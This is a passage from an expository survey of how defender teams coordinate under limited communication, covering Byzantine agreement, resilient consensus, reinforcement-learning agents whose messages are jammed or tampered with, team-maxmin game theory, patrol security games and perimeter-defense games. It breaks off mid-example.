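Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can do better. A defender must not act if no messages arrive, and must act if all messages arrive and everyone is ready. They connect these two cases by a chain of R steps. At each step, the probability of acting can rise by at most the allowed chance of disagreement. The probability has to rise from 0 to 1 over the chain, so the allowed chance of disagreement must be at least 1/R.

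Getting the risk down to 0.001 therefore takes 1,000 rounds against this attacker, whereas three copies were enough against independent losses. Those rounds would take 100 seconds at 0.1 seconds each, the speed of the network Ullah and colleagues simulated. Even then, the protocol only prevents the defenders from acting out of step, and an attacker who blocks every message can still stop them from acting at all. If at least one message gets through in every round, the lowest disagreement probability that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's proof allows shrinks in proportion to 3^(−R), so far faster protocols may be possible.

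### Traitors among the generals

A captured defender can do more harm than a broken link, because it can tell different teammates different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) ask how a commander can send an order to several lieutenants when some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the one the commander sent.

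Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, so it must obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" must obey that order. If the commander is the traitor and sent both orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

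In general, a group that must tolerate m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members. Lamport and his co-authors prove this by letting each of three generals play the parts of up to m members of a larger group, so that a method for 3m members would also solve the impossible case of three. The minimum stays the same even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Four defenders can therefore cope if the attacker has compromised one of them. Suppose defender 1 reports the attacked gate to the other three, who then tell one another what they heard. Each of the three goes to the gate named in most of its three reports, or to a gate agreed beforehand if there is no majority.

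| What the compromised defender does | Reports that the loyal recipients hold | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 4 claims to have heard "C" when defender 1 reported A | A, A, C | A |
| Defender 1 sends A to two teammates and B to the third | A, A, B | A |
| Defender 1 sends a different gate to each teammate | A, B, C | the agreed gate |

This takes nine messages. Seven defenders, two of them traitors, need 156 messages and a third round, because they must also pass on what others reported hearing. The five agents in CAGE 4 can tolerate one traitor but not two.

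Lamport and colleagues show that with digital signatures that nobody can forge, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors, rather than only when more than two-thirds of the group is loyal. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander, and if the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing the orders they received.

The method without signatures also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Jamming breaks the first assumption, and a defender that hears nothing can't tell a jammed teammate from a captured one.

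Agreement also does not make a report true. In the second row of the table, the loyal defenders all go to A even if the attack is at C. Lamport and colleagues suggest that the generals combine everyone's observations by majority vote, which works if they are all watching the same enemy, but defenders with partial views may not be. If only one defender can see a gate, a vote can't correct a false report from it, and a signature only proves who sent the report. At least three defenders have to see a gate for the honest ones to outvote one liar.

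### Averaging with liars

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as the position along a perimeter where an intruder will cross. In a consensus algorithm, each robot repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' values. A single robot that never changes its value can pull all the other robots' values towards its own.

A common protection is the weighted mean subsequence reduced (W-MSR) algorithm. To guard against F robots that send false values, each robot ignores the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of the values below its own, then averages the rest. It doesn't need information about which robots are sending false values or how the whole network is connected. If the method works, the honest robots converge on a value within the range of their starting values.

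Whether it works depends on the pattern of links. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, state the condition for robots that send the same false value to all their neighbours. For any two separate groups of robots, either every member of one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must. This condition, called (F+1, F+1)-robustness, is necessary and sufficient when up to F robots send false values in this way.

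Four defenders in a ring fail the condition for F = 1. Suppose two adjacent defenders hold the value 0 and the other two hold 1. Each defender has one neighbour that agrees with it and one that doesn't. It discards the differing value as extreme, so the team stays split forever even though every defender is honest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) also warns that the filter can stop honest robots from agreeing when the network is too sparse.

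Adding one diagonal link to the ring meets the condition, and these five links are the fewest that work for four defenders. But the team might need to compute a specific quantity, such as the exact average of all the starting values. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) notes that if removing 2F or fewer defenders can disconnect a network, F coordinated liars can prevent agreement on some of these quantities, whatever method the team uses. In the five-link network, removing the two defenders on the diagonal disconnects the other two from each other. With all six links, the remaining two stay connected whichever two are removed.

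A liar that sends different values to different neighbours is harder to filter out. Lee and Panagou give a stronger condition that suffices against such liars, but no network of fewer than five robots can meet it when F = 1. Four defenders can still reach agreement by relaying and comparing reports, as in the table above, but this takes more messages than simple averaging. Robots that guard an area by consensus must also maintain a suitable pattern of links as they move.

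### Learned messages under jamming

Teams trained by reinforcement learning often learn what to send as well as how to act. Their messages are lists of numbers that a teammate's neural network uses directly but a person can't easily read. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, by Hu and colleagues, tests how such teams perform when most messages are lost.

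They trained teams in five scenarios of the computer game StarCraft II, where each agent sees only the units around it and broadcasts a summary of its internal state and its last action at every step. All messages arrived during training. The researchers then froze the teams and dropped each message on each link with probability 0.9, so a run of missing messages lasted ten steps on average. They also tested Herald, an added module that tracks how each teammate's state changes over time, predicts the missing messages and estimates how reliable each prediction is. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes that each team won.

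| Scenario | All messages arrive | 90% lost, gaps ignored | 90% lost, last message reused | 90% lost, Herald | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 93.0 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| Eight agents | 81.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Five agents of two types | 80.8 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 79.3 | 50.6 |
| Six agents in a corridor | 57.9 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 6.1 |
| Five agents against six | 39.3 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 30.1 | 2.5 |

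Message loss hurt some teams much more than others. Eight agents that ignored the gaps won nearly as often as before, while the team in the corridor lost about three-quarters of its wins. Reusing old messages was sometimes worse than having none, such as when five agents faced six. Herald kept 92.1% of the original win rate on average, but only 77% in that scenario, which was the hardest. It also worked when losses came in bursts, although the gaps in that test were only 1.43 times as long as without bursts.

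These figures measure how much the teams had come to depend on messages, not how much messages are worth. All the teams had trained with perfect communication, and Hu and colleagues did not train any to play without it. A team designed to work without messages might lose far less, as in the perimeter simulations of Vijay and colleagues. The comparison with rival repair methods is also weakened because two of them were designed for teams that retrain on a lossy channel, but Hu and colleagues attached them to frozen teams. When they briefly trained the agents together with the two methods' modules, the teams won at most 1% of episodes.

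The losses were also random. The opponent was the game's built-in program, which did not choose when to jam, so the experiment tests something closer to independent losses than to Varghese and Lynch's attacker.

### Learned messages under tampering

Hu and colleagues also replaced some messages in the corridor scenario with false ones while 90% of genuine messages were still being lost. Even at the lowest rate of tampering, false messages were as common as genuine ones. The most harmful came from an attacker who used inside knowledge of the receiving agent to design messages that would change its decision. These significantly reduced the win rate even at the lowest rate of tampering. Replaying old messages did the least harm.

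When the attacker randomly changed 10 of the 33 values in a message, the team could win more often than with no attack, because it received a message that was two-thirds correct when it would otherwise have received nothing. In this case, filtering out false messages made the team worse off. A test that combines heavy message loss with mild tampering can therefore make a team look more resistant to false messages than it is.

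Hu and colleagues added a verifier that compares each message with the sender's predicted behaviour and with what other teammates report. It restored much of the lost performance, including when the attacker had taken over whole agents, which it had not encountered in training. But they trained a separate verifier for each type of tampering and tested it against that type, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Unlike the Byzantine and W-MSR results, the verifier comes with no guarantee against an attacker who learns to imitate a teammate's normal behaviour.

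A more selective attacker can do more damage. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies attacks on the messages to a single agent, including which agent to target and when. Its largest improvements over earlier attacks came in complex environments and against communication methods designed to be more robust. Defences that withstand random tampering may therefore be much weaker against an attacker who picks the target.

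### When to stay silent

Even a message that arrives intact can help the attacker. A radio transmission can give away the sender's position, and encryption does not hide it. A sudden burst of messages may also show an intruder that the defenders have seen it, or which side they are about to reinforce.

The message penalty c in the gates example can represent this risk if c is the probability that a transmission reveals the team and makes it lose the episode. As before, even a team that reports only attacks does better to stay silent once c exceeds 1/2.

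If defenders report only attacks, they transmit rarely, but a jammer can block a warning and make the silence look like an all-clear. Defenders can instead report at fixed intervals, so that a missing report is a warning and the timing reveals nothing about what they have seen. However, this gives the attacker a regular signal from which to locate them.

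## What a team loses against an attacker when it cannot coordinate

Without messages, the best plan for the three gates stops two out of three random attacks but never stops an attack at C. An attacker who had watched the team for a while would always attack C and get through.

The defenders therefore have to randomise. Security models usually assume that the attacker knows the team's strategy, including every probability in it, but not how the random draws turn out. A lone guard can deal with such an attacker by choosing a gate at random. But two guards who must meet at the same gate will often end up at different ones if each chooses independently.

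### Three levels of coordination

Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, study teams whose members share one payoff and face an attacker who gains whatever they lose. They compare three regimes:

- With messages during play, the defenders can share everything they observe, and each can act on all of it.
- With agreement before play only, the defenders choose a joint plan at random before they start, using random numbers that the attacker can't see. Each then carries out its own part without further contact.
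- With neither, each defender makes its own random choices, independently of the others.

The team-maxmin value is the highest expected payoff that the team can guarantee against an attacker who knows its strategy. If U is the team's payoff and a is the attacker's choice, the value with neither form of communication is

v_No = max over (σ₁, …, σₖ) of min over a of E[U | σ₁, …, σₖ, a]

where σᵢ is the random strategy of defender i and the k defenders draw independently. With agreement before play, the team can choose any joint probability distribution μ over complete team plans:

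v_Cor = max over μ of min over a of E[U | μ, a]

The value with messages, v_Com, has the same form as v_Cor, but the plans can base each defender's action on what all the defenders have seen. Each regime allows every strategy that the next weaker one allows, so v_Com ≥ v_Cor ≥ v_No.

Even the lowest of these values requires some coordination, because the defenders must choose probabilities that work well together. In the gates example, suppose defender 1 always goes to B when it sees nothing, defender 2 always goes to A when it sees nothing, and the attacker always attacks C. The team always loses, yet neither defender can improve the result by being the only one to switch to C. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the worst Nash equilibrium can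 be arbitrarily worse than the team-maxmin value, even with two defenders who have two actions each.

### The three gates against a strategic attacker

As before, defender 1 sees only gate A, defender 2 sees only gate B, and they win only if both go to the attacked gate. A defender that sees an attack should go to it. The only open question is what to do after seeing nothing. Let defender 1 then go to B with probability p and to C otherwise, and let defender 2 go to A with probability q and to C otherwise. If they draw independently, they stop an attack

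- at A with probability q,
- at B with probability p,
- at C with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

The attacker picks the gate where the team is least likely to stop an attack, so the team does best by making the probabilities at all three gates equal. That requires p = q = (1 − p)², or p² − 3p + 1 = 0, which gives p = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. No other choice does better, because if p and q were both above 0.382, the probability of stopping an attack at C would be below 0.618² ≈ 0.382.

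With shared randomness, the defenders can toss a coin together before they start. On heads, they use the old plan, which stops attacks at A and B. On tails, both go to C whenever they see nothing, which stops attacks at C. They stop any attack with probability 0.5, and they can't do better without messages. Defender 1 has to choose between B and C when it sees nothing, so the probabilities of stopping attacks at those two gates can't add up to more than 1.

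| What the defenders do | Attack at A | Attack at B | Attack at C | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the old plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each draws with the best probabilities | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Toss one coin together beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exchange messages both ways | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strategy in the second row is also the one the defenders learned by copying a teacher who sees everything. They won 5/12 of the time against random attacks, but an attacker who knows their strategy reduces that to 1/4.

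A one-way message has the same value as the shared coin. If defender 1 reports what it sees, defender 2 always knows which gate is under attack. Defender 1 can then toss its own coin between B and C, and the team stops at least half of all attacks. Adding shared randomness doesn't help, because defender 1 still can't tell B from C.

With shared randomness, the team also loses nothing if the attacker learns its probabilities. Suppose the attacker doesn't know them and attacks C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. A team without messages can then win at most half the time, and a well-chosen plan achieves this. A team that tosses a shared coin wins half the time whether or not the attacker knows its strategy. A team whose members draw independently can guarantee a win probability of only 0.382, so the attacker gains from learning its probabilities. The outcome of the shared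 coin must still stay secret, because an attacker who knew it would attack C on heads and A on tails, and would always win.

### How large the loss can be

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as v_Cor / v_No, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the gates example it is 0.5/0.382, or about 1.31. For games in which all players move once and at the same time, they prove that the maximum price is m^(n−2), where m is the number of actions per player and n is the number of players, including the attacker.

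A game of pure matching reaches this limit. The attacker picks one of m gates, the defenders see nothing, and they win only if they all pick the attacker's gate. With shared randomness, they choose one gate together and win with probability 1/m. If they draw independently, each of the n − 1 defenders matches the attacker with probability 1/m, so they all match with probability 1/m^(n−1). Five defenders guarding ten gates would win one time in ten with shared randomness, but one time in 100,000 with independent draws.

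The upper limit comes from turning a joint strategy into independent ones. One defender plays each of its actions with the same probability as in the joint strategy. Every other defender chooses with equal probability among the actions it uses in the joint strategy. Any combination of actions in the joint strategy still occurs with at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original probability, and since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that share of its value.

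In the gates example, this method replaces the shared coin with a separate fair coin for each defender. Each defender uses two plans, so the guarantee is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is exactly the value in the second row of the table. The best independent strategy achieves 0.382, so the method achieves its guarantee but can fall well short of the best independent strategy.

In the three-gate example, better sensors partly make up for the lack of shared randomness. If neither defender could see anything, the game would be pure matching with m = 3, and the team would win 1/3 of the time with shared randomness and 1/9 without it, a ratio of 3. When each defender sees one gate, the ratio is 1.31.

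### A teammate who only watches

Celli and Gatti measure the value of messages during play using a "spy", a team member who sees the attacker's choice but can only report it. The other defenders see nothing and must all pick the attacker's choice, as in pure matching.

If the defenders can send messages, the spy tells everyone where to go and the team always wins. If they can only agree before play, the team wins with probability 1/m. If they can do neither, it wins with probability 1/m^(n−2), because the n − 2 defenders other than the spy must match the attacker independently. For three gates, a spy and two other defenders, the probabilities are 1, 1/3 and 1/9.

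Without messages during play, the spy is useless, since it has no actions of its own and nobody learns what it sees. The same would be true of a perimeter camera or a network intrusion detector that couldn't alert the defenders in time. But even an eight-bit message, like those in CAGE 4, can name one of 256 targets, so a link far too small for a full report may be enough to send the one fact the defenders need.

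Celli and Gatti also relate these losses to the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. In a game with 2,048 possible endings, a team's value with messages can be about 45 times its value with only an agreement before play, and 1,024 times its value with neither.

These figures assume that the attacker can't overhear the messages. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, give an example in which it can. One teammate learns a random bit and announces a bit in public. The other teammate and the opponent then both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the team can guarantee only −1/2 without shared randomness, because the opponent learns as much from the announcement as the teammate does.

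If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand, the value rises to 0. The first teammate announces the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The second teammate knows how the coin landed and always recovers the bit, while the opponent can only guess and is right half the time. The coin works as an encryption key, so shared randomness can protect a team's messages as well as coordinate its actions.

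### More communication makes the problem easier to compute

Communication improves the team's best strategy and makes it easier to find. Celli and Gatti prove that v_Com can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, however many defenders there are. Defenders who share everything act as one player who never forgets, which leaves a two-player game that linear programming can solve efficiently.

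If defenders cannot send messages during play, the problem is at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This holds even for two defenders who can agree on a plan beforehand. If they can neither agree beforehand nor send messages, even approximating the value is hard, and Basilico and colleagues note that the best probabilities can be irrational, as in the gates example, where the probability is (3 − √5)/2. These results concern running time relative to the size of the full game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the compact descriptions used to show that team planning is NEXP-hard.

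*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes a team as a single player with imperfect recall, who forgets what it saw as defender 1 when it acts as defender 2. The paper treats the price of uncorrelation as a special case of the "value of recall", the factor by which a player's payoff changes when it remembers everything. In some games, remembering more can hurt a player, because the other player then trusts it less and refuses to cooperate. A team whose attacker gains exactly what the team loses doesn't face this risk, because the team can always ignore the extra information.

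A team that can only agree beforehand has one advantage: its list of plans can be short. Celli and Gatti prove that there is always a best strategy that mixes no more joint plans than the attacker has sequences of moves. The hard part is finding the right plans. Their algorithm uses a standard technique called column generation:

1. Start with an attacker who chooses at random, and find the team's best joint plan against it.
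2. Work out the best strategies for both sides if the team can use only the plans found so far.
3. Find the team's best joint plan against the attacker's new strategy. If it is not already on the list, add it and return to step 2.

Within an hour, the algorithm solved three-player games with more than 2,000 possible endings. The method for teams with messages handled more than 16,000.

Carminati and colleagues instead extend the imaginary coordinator, with its rules for every private observation, to games against an opponent. The resulting problem has size at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision and k measures how unequally informed the teammates are. For example, k is 1 if all teammates know the same things, and 24 if two poker players collude and each may hold any of 12 cards.

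The experiments compare the method with a recent column-generation method on small poker games in which two players collude against a third. The times below include set-up.

| Game | Positions | k | Coordinator method | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, up to five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 seconds | more than 6 hours |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
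| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | ran out of memory | 1.4 seconds |

The coordinator method solved a game with over a million positions faster than one with 8,401, because the teammates in the larger game had far less private information. Column generation was faster on the smaller game.

The coordinator method is poorly suited to network defence because each agent has too many possible observations. In CAGE 4, an agent guarding 16 machines, with two flags for each, could see 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. An exact solution would need much coarser observations. The problem is even harder if the attackers also form a team that can't communicate during play. Carminati and colleagues prove that this version belongs to complexity classes that theorists believe lie beyond NP, even when each team has only a few members.

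### Separate agencies

Human security organisations also fail to coordinate their random choices. In the port of New York, the US Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boat patrols. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, studies how much protection defenders lose this way. The attacker knows how often the patrols cover each target and attacks the one that benefits it most. The price of miscoordination is the defenders' payoff when they schedule all patrols jointly, divided by their payoff when each agency draws its own schedule independently.

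The simplest example has three equally valuable targets in a row. Boat 1 can cover the first or second, and boat 2 can cover the second or third. A joint schedule leaves one target open, chosen uniformly at random, so each target is covered with probability 2/3. If the boats draw independently, each covers its own outer target with probability x, and the middle target is open with probability x², when both boats are at the outer ones. The best choice of x makes all three targets equally likely to be covered, so 1 − x² = x and x ≈ 0.618. The joint schedule's coverage is therefore 0.667/0.618, or about 1.08, times as high.

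The team loses less by not coordinating here than at the gates, because one boat is enough to protect a target. If two boats independently choose the same target, the second is wasted, but the target is still safe. Defenders who must meet at a gate lose the game if they don't choose the same one.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, when targets are identical, a coordinated team does at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.582, times as well as an uncoordinated one, however many defenders there are. A joint schedule never needs to send two defenders to the same target at once. If each defender keeps its probabilities from that schedule but draws independently, some visits overlap. At worst, the overlap cuts a target's coverage to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it was. In pure matching, by contrast, the advantage of coordinating grows exponentially with the size of the team.

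They also show that the worst case for identical targets is at least 4/3. Suppose there are d boats and d + 1 targets in a row, and each boat can cover either of two neighbouring targets. A joint schedule leaves only one target open at a time, so with many boats the coverage of each target approaches 1. Independent boats can't give every target a coverage probability of 0.75. The first boat would have to spend at least three-quarters of its time on the first target, leaving at most a quarter for the second. The second boat would then have to spend at least half its time on the second target. The same holds for each later boat, so the last boat has at most half its time left for the last target.

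If targets differ in value, the price of miscoordination has no upper limit. Jiang and colleagues show this with the same three targets and two boats. An attack on the middle target is disastrous for the defenders whether or not a boat is there, and the attacker finds that target extremely tempting when it is uncovered, so the boats must cover it practically all the time. An attack on an outer target gives the defenders a payoff of x if a boat is there and 1 if not.

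With a joint schedule, the boats take turns in the middle, so each outer target has a boat half the time and the defenders earn (1 + x)/2. If the boats randomize their positions independently, one of them must always stay in the middle. The attacker then strikes the outer target that boat leaves unguarded, and the defenders earn only 1. When x = 99, the defenders earn 50 times as much under a joint schedule as they do when randomizing independently.

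### One agency after another

Even when the agencies draw independently, they are assumed to choose their probabilities together. Jiang and colleagues therefore also study sequential commitment, in which each agency chooses the best schedule given those already fixed and ignores agencies that have yet to choose.

A team that cannot coordinate can lose most of its protection even when all targets are equally valuable. Suppose there are two groups of nine targets. Boat 1 can protect the whole first group at once, or any single target in the second. Boat 2 can protect the whole second group at once, or any single target in the first. Together they can protect all 18 targets. But if boat 1 plans as if it were alone, it covers each target with probability 1/10. If boat 2 then does the same, no target has more than a 20% chance of protection.

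To test more realistic cases, Jiang and colleagues simulated two patrol boats on a map of the port of Boston. Each boat leaves its base, inspects some targets and must return within a time limit. They drew the target values at random 100 times, using fairly similar values in one test and very unequal ones in another, and varied the time limit. The table gives the highest average ratio of the payoff from joint scheduling to the payoff from each alternative.

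| Target values | Independent draws, probabilities chosen together | Sequential commitment, worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1.038 | 1.749 |
| Very unequal | 1.434 | 3.347 |

When the values were similar, the two agencies lost almost nothing by drawing independently, as long as they had chosen their probabilities together. They did much worse when they chose the probabilities one after the other, and with very unequal values they lost about 70% of the payoff in the worst order. Having the same agency always choose first avoided the most extreme losses. Agencies without a joint command might therefore recover much of the loss by agreeing on probabilities, or even just on who plans first.

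The losses were largest at intermediate time limits. With little time, the two boats' routes hardly overlapped, so there was little to coordinate. The uncoordinated boats began to catch up when time was plentiful, because a joint schedule already protected everything. Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the case with very unequal values unfavourable, modelling those values on the example in which the loss from not coordinating has no limit.

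### Why random games show small losses

Celli and Gatti also measured losses in randomly generated games and found them far smaller than the worst case. In three-player games with 2,048 possible endings, the team's value with messages averaged less than twice its value with agreement before play, compared with about 45 times in the worst case.

The difference comes mainly from the payoffs. In the random games, a computer drew each payoff uniformly between 0 and 1, so a team that failed to coordinate usually still earned something. In the worst cases, the team earns nothing unless everyone makes the right choice. If two defenders in pure matching at three gates still earned half the full payoff when they failed to match the attacker, shared randomness would give them 2/3 and independent draws 5/9, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 3.

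Random games are therefore weak evidence about defences in which a near miss still lets the intruder in. A ratio below 2 can also mean a large loss. At the gates, the team loses almost a quarter of its wins without shared randomness, although the ratio is only 1.31. The Boston simulations are more informative because they use a real map and real limits on the patrols, but their target values are invented and they cover only two boats.

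### Patrols that run late

In the Boston simulations, the boats always keep to their schedules. *Unleashing Dec-MDPs in Security Games* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues) studies metro patrols that can fall behind schedule. A patrol that stops to question someone may miss its train and reach the next station after a teammate has left, and its teammates don't know about the delay. *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) explains that radios may not work underground, that jamming meant to stop anyone from setting off a bomb may block phones, and that a transmission could reveal a patrol's position.

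Meeting at a station matters because several patrols protect it better than one. If each patrol independently catches an attacker with probability ξ, at least one of k patrols catches it with probability 1 − (1 − ξ)^k. With ξ = 0.6, one patrol has a 60% chance of catching the attacker and two have an 84% chance.

A delayed patrol can't keep to a fixed timetable, so each of the team's plans is a joint policy, which specifies where every patrol goes next from any station at any time. A late patrol looks up the action for its current place and time. To guard against the attacker, the team chooses among several such policies at random before it starts. The model also includes emergencies, such as a bomb threat that takes one patrol off duty. The whole team learns of this through an emergency channel, and the remaining patrols switch to a policy that covers for the missing one.

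The problem satisfies the independence conditions that make team planning easier, since each patrol knows its own position and can't delay the others. Even so, the exact solvers that Shieh and colleagues tried couldn't handle more than four targets. Shieh and colleagues used column generation again, but with a shortcut for finding each new joint policy. The algorithm plans for one patrol at a time and counts only the protection each patrol adds to those already planned. This method scales to 35 targets but may not find the best possible solution.

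When the algorithm kept revising the patrols until none could improve on its own, the individual joint policies got better, but the final random mixture hardly improved. A mixture can make up for weaknesses in the policies it combines.

In simulations with a 5% chance of delay at each step, teams that planned for delays did much better than teams that assumed none would happen. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because patrols that hadn't planned for delays stopped when one occurred, whereas real patrols would probably carry on.

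The chance of delay is only an estimate. Shieh and colleagues tested policies planned for a 5% chance when the true chance was 10%. Policies with a single fixed action for each place and time lost more than 30% of their value, while policies that chose randomly among good actions lost less than 10%. Payoffs in these games ran from −10 to 10, so the percentages depend partly on where zero falls on the scale. However, the randomised policies also achieved the higher payoff in this test, although the fixed policies did better when the estimate was right.

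## How sensing range and links change the guarding of an area

In the patrol games, the success of an attack depends on whether a defender is at the target when it happens. Robots guarding an open area can also see an intruder coming and move to meet it, so the outcome depends on distances and speeds. Researchers have solved several of these games exactly under full observability, which this literature calls full information. Those solutions provide a baseline for calculating how much worse the defence does with limited sensing and missing links.

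### Matching defenders to intruders

*Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) studies defenders that move along the edge of a convex region while intruders approach from outside. The intruders are fewer than the defenders and no faster, and each defender can capture only one intruder. Every player knows all positions at all times.

The solution starts with one defender and one intruder. On a straight fence, suppose the defender runs at 1 metre per second and the intruder at ν < 1. If the intruder is h metres from the fence, the defender can stop it whenever the point of the fence directly opposite the intruder is at most

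h · √(1 − ν²) / ν

metres away. An intruder's best attempt is to run diagonally, away from the defender. With ν = 0.8 the limit is 0.75h, so a defender can stop an intruder 4 metres out if it has at most 3 metres to go to the opposite point.

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (2016) turns these one-on-one results into a team plan. The plan considers every pair in which the defender can stop the intruder, then selects as many pairs as possible without using any defender or intruder twice. This selection is called a maximum matching, and a computer can find it quickly. Each matched defender then pursues its own intruder as if the others did not exist, and the team captures at least as many intruders as there are pairs in the matching.

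Suppose defender 1 stands at the 0-metre mark of the fence and defender 2 at 4 metres. Intruder A is opposite the 2-metre mark and intruder B opposite 6 metres, both 4 metres from the fence. Defender 1 can stop only A, while defender 2 can stop either. The matching therefore sends defender 1 to A and defender 2 to B, and the team captures both.

Matching overlooks intruders that two defenders can stop only together. Suppose the defenders stand at 0 and 10 metres and an intruder is 5 metres out, opposite the midpoint. Neither defender can stop it alone, because each is 5 metres from the midpoint and the limit for a single defender is 3.75. But if both run towards the midpoint, they reach it in 5 seconds, while the intruder needs 6.25. Shishika and colleagues add these pincer movements to the assignment and still compute it in polynomial time. They prove that for a certain class of starting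 positions neither side can improve on the resulting strategies. In tests with 40 defenders and 39 intruders, adding pincers raised the guaranteed number of captures by up to about 15 compared with matching alone.

### Which steps need the full state

Only some steps of this solution depend on knowing everything.

| Step | What a defender must know |
|---|---|
| Decide whether it can stop a given intruder | Its own position and the intruder's |
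| Match defenders to intruders | The positions of all defenders and all intruders |
| Carry out a pincer | The intruder's position, the partner's position and that the partner is coming |
| Pursue an assigned intruder | Its own position and the intruder's |
| Revise the assignment as everyone moves | All positions, up to date |

With only a local view, a defender can therefore pursue an intruder but can't work out the matching. In the fence example, suppose defender 2 sees both intruders but not defender 1. A and B are equally far away, and defender 2 can't tell that a teammate can handle A. If it chooses at random, B gets through half the time. A pincer also fails if only one defender attempts it, and that defender has left its post. Shishika and colleagues leave local sensing and communication to future work.

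Vijay and colleagues designed a perimeter policy to work without messages by replacing the matching with a local rule. Each defender considers only intruders that are closer to it than its nearest visible teammate is. If two defenders pursue the same intruder, the distance between them shrinks until the farther one drops the intruder and looks for another. Letting defenders announce their targets raised the capture rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The neural networks trained on perimeter defence that the researchers cite still need messages to settle such conflicts.

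However, the detection radius in these simulations was four times the radius of the protected disc. Defenders on the rim are at most two disc radii apart, so each one always saw every teammate. The simulations therefore show that seeing teammates can replace hearing from them, but they did not test the rule with teammates out of view. When attacks were concentrated on one side, the auction with full communication still caught 3.6 percentage points more intruders than the silent policy, and 6.4 points more at the highest concentration.

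Some full-information strategies also leave no room for delay. Otte and Groß (2026), in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, consider an attacker that is faster than the defenders and starts right next to a guarded part of the perimeter. The defender blocking it runs in the same direction but gradually falls behind, while all the others run the opposite way round to meet the attacker. If n defenders each cover a stretch of length d and move at speed v, and the attacker moves at speed u, the longest perimeter they can hold is

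C = n·d + (n − 1) · d · 2v / (u − v)

Four defenders that each cover 1 metre and run at 1 metre per second can guard 7 metres against an attacker running at 3 metres per second. Standing still, they would cover only 4 metres. But when the attacker turns round, every defender must turn at once, including those on the far side. If they learn of the turn 0.1 seconds late, a gap of 0.2 metres can still be open when the attacker arrives.

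### How far a team must see to guard a path

A game on graphs shows how much a longer sensing range can reduce the number of defenders needed. In the *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (2021), or dDAB, both sides move units along the edges of a graph, and the attacker wins if it ever has more units than the defender at any location. In each round, the attacker sees the defender's move before making its own.

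Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, study a version in which the defender must hold only the nodes of one path, which is a shortest route between its two ends. The defender sees attacking units only within k steps of the path, while the attacker sees all the defending units. For a path of L nodes and Y attacking units, the number of defending units X must satisfy

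X ≥ (3 · ⌊L / (2k + 3)⌋ + min{L mod (2k + 3), 3}) · Y

⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod" gives the remainder after division. This many units is enough on every graph, though some graphs may need fewer. With any smaller number, the attacker can win on at least one graph.

The formula contains a 3 because the path is a shortest route. A node off the path can be next to at most three path nodes, which must be consecutive, because otherwise going through that node would be a shortcut. An attacker there can step onto any of the three after the defenders have moved, so all three need a guard. The defenders therefore form platoons of three that move together, each responsible for a segment of 2k + 3 nodes. A platoon in the middle of its segment leaves k nodes uncovered on either side. If an attacker comes into view k steps from the path, the platoon has just enough time to reach either end.

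One example is a path with nodes 1 to 5 and one attacker. Nodes x and y are off the path, with x next to nodes 1, 2 and 3, and y next to nodes 3, 4 and 5. A hidden node z connects x and y.

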